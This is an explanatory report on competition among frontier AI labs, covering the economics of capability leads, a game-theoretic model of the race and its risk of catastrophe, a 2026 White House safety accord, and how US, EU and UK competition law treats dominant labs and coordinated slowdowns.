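Suppose a task done by Alder's model is worth $100 to a customer, the same task done by Birch's model is worth $90, and each lab pays $20 to run its model. If Birch sells at cost, Alder can charge up to $30 before the customer prefers Birch. Alder's profit is at most $10 per task, the difference in value between the two models, even though the work is worth $100.

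If Alder sells 100 million tasks a month and its lead is worth $10 a task, the lead earns it $1 billion a month. A model that cost $3 billion to develop then pays for itself in three months, or in six weeks if the lead is worth $20 a task. A small lead that lasts a few months can be enough to recover the cost of development, and leads of that kind already exist.

The customer keeps most of the value in this example, and the same seems to be true of real AI products. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than companies earn from them.

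### Control that outlasts the lead

Temporary profit ends when Birch catches up, unless Alder's customers find it expensive to leave. Suppose Birch pulls ahead and its model is worth $10 more per task at the same price. A customer that buys 100,000 tasks a month would gain $1 million a month by switching. If switching costs $6 million, the customer should stay unless it expects Birch to be ahead for more than six months. So Alder has to be ahead while customers are choosing a supplier, and after that it only has to stay close. Coding agents could weaken this kind of control by making it cheaper to move software between suppliers.

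*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the competition for commercial leadership as a contest in which arriving first improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee that it wins. In the main version, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. The table applies Gan's formula to a lab with two rivals that are level with each other. The last column assumes the contest is twice as decisive.

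| Head start | Chance of winning, main version | Chance of winning, twice as decisive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| 6 months | 44% | 55% |
| 1 year | 55% | 75% |
| 2 years | 75% | 95% |
| 3 years | 88% | 99% |

In the main version of the model, a lab needs a head start of more than three years for a 90% chance of winning the market. The leading American labs are only weeks apart, so each would have close to a one-in-three chance. But nobody has measured how decisive a head start is. If customers could switch freely, the winner would be decided almost by chance, and if early customers never left, the first lab would almost certainly win.

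### Domination

Dominating every rival would take a much larger lead. The hardest obstacle is probably nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might weaken it, for example by finding a rival's missiles and submarines, or by directing autonomous weapons to destroy them or their command systems, but they doubt that being one capability level ahead would be enough.

A leader would need an almost total advantage to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. If it could destroy 95% of a rival's 400 warheads, it would still face 20, which is enough to deter most attacks.

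The leader would also have little time to use its advantage. Suppose AI designs a new weapon that takes two years to build in large numbers, and the follower gets an equally good design seven months after the leader. If both build at the same speed, only the leader has the weapon from month 24 to month 31. If both built faster, this period would start sooner but still last seven months. The leader would have to disarm its rivals or stop their AI programmes in that time. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and the Soviet Union still built one.

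A leader might gain power more easily at home than abroad. Cunningham and colleagues warn that fast technological change could give political elites a temporary burst of power, which they could use to capture institutions. Courts and legislatures take years to adapt, so a lead of a few months might matter more against them than against a foreign military.

### Why research ability may not bring revenue or power

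All three prizes depend on what a lab's AI can do outside the lab, but the feedback loop needs only AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call that skill a narrow capability and call the abilities that raise economic output broad capabilities.

Narrow capabilities may rise faster because the work is easy to check. A computer can test within minutes or hours whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that worked. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in software, games, mathematics and similar areas. Negotiating a contract or running a hospital gives slower and less certain feedback. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that their broad capabilities have sped up as much.

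Cunningham and colleagues express the difference with an extra term, the change in how strongly broad capabilities respond to better algorithms. For broad capabilities to accelerate along with algorithmic efficiency, the total elasticity plus this term must be above one. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency makes the response 0.3% weaker. The sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so the lab's algorithms improve ever faster while growth in its broad capabilities slows.

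Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The labs' revenue has grown far faster than those figures might suggest, so customers evidently expect larger gains or are already getting benefits that executives can't see in their firm's results.

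A narrow lead can still be valuable. Software is a large market, and hacking is also easy to check because an attack either succeeds or fails. A lab could therefore have dangerous cyber capabilities long before its AI could plan a war or manage weapons factories. Narrow progress might also spread to messier fields. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from very few examples while in use, which would quickly help it in those fields.

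### Gan's model of the race

Gan asks how much the contest for commercial leadership speeds up AI development. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The capability scale is the same as in Gan's model of two countries and ends at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab, such as losing control of an AI, destroys the value of all three. Slower development gives safety research more time to reduce that danger.

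If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps some value, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times that amount. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 35%, which adds about 2.5% to its expected payoff. Getting paid sooner adds another 0.25%. Because the lab bears only a third of the danger its speed creates, it slows down only if a month's delay reduces the total danger by three times its own gain, or about 8.3%. (The danger here is the risk in each month added up over the whole period, which is not quite the same as the probability of catastrophe.)

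A rule that sets the same research share for every lab leaves their chances of winning unchanged, so the labs together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. The table shows the main results, with the time for the smaller prize calculated from Gan's formula.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
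| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs race for a prize one third as large | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Gan assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After five years a lab has about a thousand times as much compute, so even 0.06% of it, the share used for research, is more than half of what the lab owned at the start. The 69 months therefore depend on chip supplies growing at that pace for years while the labs use almost none of them for research.

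### What the 18 and 69 months rest on

The 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the 75% probability of catastrophe is also an assumption. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then sets how decisive the contest is so that this is their best choice. Only the 69 months is calculated, so the comparison is not evidence that real labs are moving almost four times too fast.

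The result depends heavily on how dangerous full speed is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule would set research at 0.72% of compute, which means about 48 months by Gan's formula. The rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The result also assumes that slowing down makes AI safer. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

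It is also hard to say how much of the gap between racing and the common rule is due to the contest. In the main case, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe, but removing it after the labs already have to count all the danger their own research creates closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the danger at full speed is 25%. Gan's paper therefore supports the claim that a contest can greatly speed up a race, but it gives no reliable figure for how much it does so today.

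### Racing for a prize that may not exist

In Gan's model, when each lab expects a prize worth three times what it would keep anyway, they all race at full speed, even if the prize turns out to be worth nothing. If they knew there was no prize, they would take 55 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12% instead of 75%.

Governments face a similar problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to describe how supporters of racing see it. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points when they could have had 3.

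If no lead could ever bring domination, racing alone would be worth only 2.5 points and holding back alone would be worth 1. Each country should then hold back if it expects the other to do so, because holding back together is worth 3 points. But it should race if it expects the other to race, because racing together is worth 2 points. A government may therefore race even if it knows domination is impossible, because it thinks its rival believes otherwise.

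The belief can also cause a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country has a reason to attack first if it thinks advanced AI will let a rival dominate it. A government that merely believes a rival's AI can locate its nuclear missiles could become more willing to launch them.

One reply is that AI labs would race for ordinary profits anyway. In the earlier example, a lead of a few months pays for a new model, so Alder and Birch have good reason to hurry even if neither expects to control the market. Gan's own checks partly support this. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would use more than half their compute for research even with no contest, because being paid sooner outweighs the small share of the danger that each lab bears. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although those surveys don't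 assume a fast race.

Gan's model leaves out ordinary profits, so its labs earn nothing from customers along the way. In reality, customers pay more for better models, which gives labs a reason to do more research, but serving those customers uses compute that could go to research. A lab that wanted only ordinary profits would stop adding research when the next billion dollars spent on it no longer paid for itself, while a lab that expected to win the whole market would keep spending past that point.

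The reply is much weaker for governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if advanced AI can't bring domination, losing the race is far less frightening, since the winner can't dominate the other countries combined and they may eventually catch up. So persuading people that domination is unattainable would probably calm the rivalry between countries more than the competition between labs.

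### Sharing every result at once

Gan finds that the contest disappears if every lab publishes its capability research immediately. All the labs then work from the same knowledge and arrive together, so no lab can improve its chances by working faster. Each lab's research also advances the shared frontier, which raises the danger for everyone, including that lab. The labs therefore choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule.

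Burtsev's simulation, in which sharing sped up the whole field, seems to show the opposite. But Burtsev's labs keep working just as hard when they share, so each gains from the others' discoveries, whereas Gan's labs can choose to work less and pooling their research doesn't make it more productive. Real sharing would probably both help labs learn from each other and lead them to work less, so it might not slow AI down even if it stopped any one lab from getting ahead.

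Gan also lists ways real publication falls short. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does, a lab that keeps some research private still has a reason to hurry, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. Ordinary leaks therefore don't remove the contest, because a lab that expects its ideas to reach rivals in six months can still profit from them until then.

### The White House Accord

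On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons;
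- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulations, though its measures could still be made into law. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

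The accord does not limit how fast labs develop AI or penalize labs that break it. Gan therefore concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up. An audit that found a serious problem might delay a model, but a rival that passed its own audit could carry on.

Audits might still make AI safer by leading labs to do more safety research. In the model, if every lab raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but the labs respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. That leaves no compute for customers, which would ruin a real lab but doesn't hurt the labs in Gan's model, so the model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up.

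A promise by one lab to slow down would also achieve little. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule for all three would reduce it to 6%. But a pledge by all three would not hold without enforcement, because each lab could gain by secretly speeding up. A joint limit on speed would also go much further than the accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and competition law might not allow it.

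## Whether competition law can respond

A government that feared one lab's lead was becoming permanent might turn to competition law (antitrust law in the US). Courts and regulators can use it against a lab that shuts its rivals out, but they can do very little about one that is simply better at research.

### Winning is legal

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market in the United States. In *Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a company breaks this rule only if it has monopoly power and gained or kept it through something other than "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competitors. A lab that pulled ahead by automating its research well would have a superior product, so that lead alone would not break the rule.

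The Court added in *Trinko* (2004) that monopoly prices are not illegal in themselves, because the chance to charge them encourages companies to take risks and innovate. In the earlier example, competition from Birch kept Alder's price at $30 for a task worth $100. If Birch gave up, Alder could charge $100 without breaking US antitrust law, provided it had not driven Birch out by unlawful means.

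Monopoly power is also hard to prove. Judges usually look for a market share well over half and barriers that will keep rivals out. In its August 2025 lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, Elon Musk's lab xAI alleged that OpenAI controlled at least 80% of the market for AI chatbots (xAI, 2025). That share depends on how a judge defines the market. It would be much smaller if the market included models sold to businesses, where Anthropic is strong. xAI also has to show that the alleged conspiracy with Apple caused its losses, which JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) calls a significant hurdle.

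Even a monopolist can usually refuse to do business with a rival. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains withdrew from a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that rival its tickets even at full price. The Court found that the company had given up profitable sales to hurt a competitor. *Trinko* severely narrowed this exception. According to Shishene Jing, a former lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a plaintiff now has to show that a monopolist gave up profitable business and that its only possible purpose was to harm competitors.

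### Stricter rules in Europe

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position. Being dominant is legal, as in the United States, but EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and unfairly high prices can count as abuse. The duty to deal with rivals is also somewhat wider than in the United States. Under *Bronner* (1998), a rival can demand access to something indispensable if a refusal would wipe out competition. In 2025 the EU's top court ruled on Google's refusal to allow another company's car-charging app on Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that access need not be indispensable when a company has built a platform for outside developers to use, though the company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. A model that a lab sells to developers looks a good deal like such a platform, but a model used only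 inside the lab does not.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, in force since 2022, lets the European Commission act without proving abuse. It places a fixed list of duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that run services such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. The Act does not list AI models among these services. A lab could become a gatekeeper only if the Commission decided that its chatbot was, for example, a search engine or a virtual assistant.

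In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for its conduct. Before giving this status, it must find that the company's market power is substantial and entrenched, looking at least five years ahead. It gave Google the status in search in October 2025. The decision covered the AI-written answers in Google's search results but left out its Gemini assistant. A five-year forecast would be hard to make for the leading AI labs, because first place among them changes hands within weeks.

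### Four ways to protect a lead

**Keeping the best model inside the lab.** An American court is very unlikely to order a lab to sell a model it has never sold. In *Aspen Skiing*, where a refusal to deal was held illegal, the company had ended an existing and profitable arrangement. In Europe a rival would have to show that it could not compete without the model, which it can't do while other labs are weeks behind the leader and open-weight models are about seven months behind. The rival's case would be stronger if one lab led all others by a year or more.

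Sharing a model with only selected companies carries more risk. Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. An article on the University of Chicago's ProMarket site warns that courts could see this as a joint refusal to deal, because members can secure their systems before their rivals can. Around 40 powerful companies also exchange technical information in the programme. But a joint refusal requires an agreement among the members to keep others out, so the claim looks weak if Anthropic chose the members by itself for security reasons.

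The leading labs' terms of use already bar customers from building rival models. These terms are almost certainly lawful for a lab without market power, since a company that pays to develop something may try to stop others from copying it for free.

A dominant lab would be in a weaker legal position if it sold its model to the public on the condition that buyers not compete with it. American courts have long treated such conditions more harshly than a plain refusal to sell. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled against a local newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. A ban on distillation would probably survive a similar challenge, because distillation copies the lab's own work. A ban on using the model for any AI research would be harder to defend, but it would do more to preserve a lead.

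**Exclusive compute deals.** A lab that buys many chips and uses them is competing in the ordinary way. A contract that stops a supplier from serving rivals can be illegal if it closes off a large part of the market. In the government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google's contracts to be the default search engine closed off about half of all American searches. No known contract between a lab and its suppliers covers close to half of the world's AI chips.

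The deals that officials have examined tie labs to cloud companies. An FTC staff report (2025) covers the partnerships between the biggest cloud providers and AI developers. Jing, who worked on that investigation, says Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic in effect required the labs to spend money on the investor's cloud. That hurts smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which can't offer billions in investment, more than it hurts any lab.

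The same arrangement could also hold a lab back. In *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation* (2025), eleven ChatGPT customers claim that Microsoft's early agreement with OpenAI inflated the price of ChatGPT, at one point to 100 to 200 times what competitors charged for the same amount of text. Microsoft replied that the partnership promotes competition, according to PYMNTS, which also reports that the alleged restrictions have eased. OpenAI has since signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

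Jing worries more about companies that supply AI labs while owning or investing in rival labs. Nvidia makes the most important AI chips and has invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it might serve those labs first when chips are scarce, though there is no public evidence that it has. Jing puts SpaceX's deal to rent compute to Anthropic at $45 billion, and that income might lead SpaceX's xAI division to compete less fiercely with Anthropic. This kind of deal could make the leader's position safer even without an exclusive contract.

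Merger law is the strongest tool for stopping a leading lab from buying a follower or hiring away its staff, because the government doesn't have to prove that anyone has a monopoly. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. American agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's market share in percent and adding up the squares. Three equal labs give 3 × 33.3², or about 3,300. If two of them merged, the total would be 66.7² + 33.3², or about 5,600. Under the agencies' 2023 guidelines, a merger is presumptively illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 to a level above 1,800. This merger would far exceed both thresholds.

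A leader can avoid some of this by hiring a follower's staff instead of buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the employees of Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot, and paid to license its models. The CMA decided that this counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. American law is less clear about such deals. Companies that agree not to hire one another's staff can face criminal charges in the United States, so labs can't legally use such agreements to stop their ideas from leaking.

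### Five years in court, seven months behind

The American government filed its search case against Google in October 2020. Judge Mehta held Google liable in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025. Google then appealed.

| Stage of the Google case | Date | Months since filing | The AI race at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government files suit | October 2020 | 0 | GPT-3 is a few months old |
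| Trial begins | September 2023 | 35 | GPT-4 has a clear lead |
| Liability | August 2024 | 46 | Several labs have caught up with GPT-4 |
| Remedies | September 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 has been out for a month |

ChatGPT did not exist when the US antitrust case over Google's search engine began. In his remedies ruling, Judge Mehta described AI chatbots as possible competitors to that search engine and extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app.

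OpenAI's early lead illustrates what such a schedule would mean for AI. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead and OpenAI therefore had most of the sales. A little over a year later, they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. If the government had sued OpenAI in September 2023 and the case had moved at the same speed as the Google case, the court would have ruled on liability in the summer of 2027 and on a remedy in the summer of 2028.

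A slow antitrust case would come too late to stop a lead that compounds. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic's capability index would rise by about 140 points during a 58-month case, while a seven-month lag equals about 17 points. By the end, the government would be asking a judge to restore competition among companies that had last been close many model generations earlier.

A slow case can still work if a company's control outlasts its lead. If contracts or switching costs keep customers from leaving, the harm remains five years later, and a judge can order the company to end it. Google was in roughly this situation, so its case is a better model for a dispute over distribution than for one over research.

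Regulators can also move faster when the conduct is public and easy to undo. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses. In December, before deciding whether the new terms were illegal, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend them. An order like that could reopen a blocked interface or suspend an exclusive contract, but it could not take away what a lab had learned from six months of automated research.

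### Whether to act before there is a monopoly

The delay is the main argument for writing rules in advance. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, draw that lesson from the search case and call for a forward-looking policy on AI in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025). The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) warn that an unregulated AI oligopoly could raise prices, favour its own products and copy its customers. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) proposes remedies that include tougher merger control and making sure that Europe's new digital rules cover AI.

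Opponents of rules set in advance think after-the-fact cases are enough. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that forcing platforms to share data, or banning whole classes of mergers, would discourage companies from building platforms and models. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, told an antitrust conference in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that concentration did not seem to be a problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* expresses more concern about the big technology companies, but also says a monopolisation case looks ambitious while several companies are still active.

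Baasch's evidence is that the labs have so far kept overtaking one another. People who expect leads to compound would answer that this is weak evidence about the period after a lab automates its research, and that regulators who wait for proof will get it too late. The disagreement is mostly about whether it is worse to regulate needlessly or to act too late. A needless rule can be repealed, though it may have scared off investment by then, whereas a permanent monopoly, if one is possible, can't be undone. That favours precautions that would do little harm if the labs stay close, such as merger control and a ban on exclusive supply contracts, but not more burdensome ones such as forced licensing.

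### What a remedy would do to research and security

If a court did find that Alder had broken the law, it could order Alder to license its models to rivals. In the earlier example, Alder's lead earned $1 billion a month on a model that cost $3 billion to develop. If Alder had to license each new model after one month, it would earn back only a third of the cost. If it could wait six months, it would earn $6 billion and still have a reason to build the next one. A licence fee could make up some of the shortfall from early licensing, but a judge would have to set it, and the *Trinko* Court doubted that judges do this well.

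Licensing the weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from. If each lab has a 10% chance of a theft in a given year, a model held by three labs has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, chance. Letting rivals use the model over the internet would avoid that, but would give them an official way to distil it. In the Google case, Mehta ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors only. But search data goes out of date, and nobody can use it to run a million automated researchers.

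A court or regulator could instead require suppliers of chips and cloud services to treat all labs alike. This would keep the leader's model secret, and it would help followers most if compute limits research. It would do nothing about a lead that comes from a better model. When chips are scarce, every chip that a regulator directs to Birch is also one that another lab can't have. Cloud companies might build fewer data centres if they could not favour the labs they invest in.

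Separation would mean, for example, making SpaceX sell xAI or making Google split its AI lab from its cloud business. Anthropic would no longer rent computing power from a competitor, but Google's lab would lose its privileged access to Google's chips, which would slow one of the few companies able to keep up with the leader. Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, so an American judge would probably need strong evidence to order a separation.

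Unlike the halves of a railway, each half of a broken-up lab could keep a full copy of the weights, code and research records, so a breakup would immediately create two equally good labs. The two would have to split the compute and staff, so each would run fewer experiments than the original, and two labs would have to guard the secrets instead of one. Blocking a merger avoids these problems and leaves the leader's incentives and security almost unchanged, although start-up investors lose some possible buyers. But it does nothing about a lead that a lab builds without acquisitions.

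### When labs agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade, is much stricter. Judges weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors under a test called the rule of reason. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that judges condemn them without hearing any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the antitrust scholar Nicholas Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

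The legal risk depends on the design. Suppose labs test their models for dangerous abilities and stop work when a model fails:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a lab that stops alone achieves little.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the labs have a better defence. One lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work.
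- If the labs sign a formal pact with one another, a judge could well find it illegal *per se*.

Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

Safety may not justify an agreement between competitors, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a judge might be more lenient toward a monitored AI pause, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. European law is not obviously more lenient. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete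 on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the agreement did not fix prices.

Much safety cooperation comes nowhere near violating competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, warnings about incidents, shared compute for safety work and common standards. Gan notes that, under a US statute, courts judge qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting by the rule of reason, and that limits on the pace of research differ from limits on prices or output. But the statute covers companies that do research together, and is a poor fit for a promise to do less research separately.

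Some labs have started cooperating despite antitrust concerns. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in mid-September the three companies had been working together for several weeks. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

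On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements, including the exchange about a waiver. Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a pact, since companies may lawfully hold the same opinion and jointly ask the government for regulation. The case would look much stronger if the labs slowed down together.

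Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Earlier in 2026, senators put a narrow one into the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By the autumn the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad one, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the request a ruse.

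The suspicion has some basis, because a slowdown that applies equally to every lab lengthens the leader's lead, measured in time, as the example of Alder and Birch showed. An exemption could therefore let the leading labs legally lengthen their lead over everyone else, whatever their motives.

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but for possible harm to consumers, not monopoly. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation began earlier in the year and that the agency expected to demand information within weeks. The news came a day after the companies signed the White House Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

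In a November survey of antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view was that the agencies should explain what they will allow, and almost nobody wanted Congress to write a special exemption. A lab can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a plan. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that labs have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC are also rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)).

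Guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, but a statute would. Felstead says that if Congress required labs to stop at certain danger levels, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. He sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.
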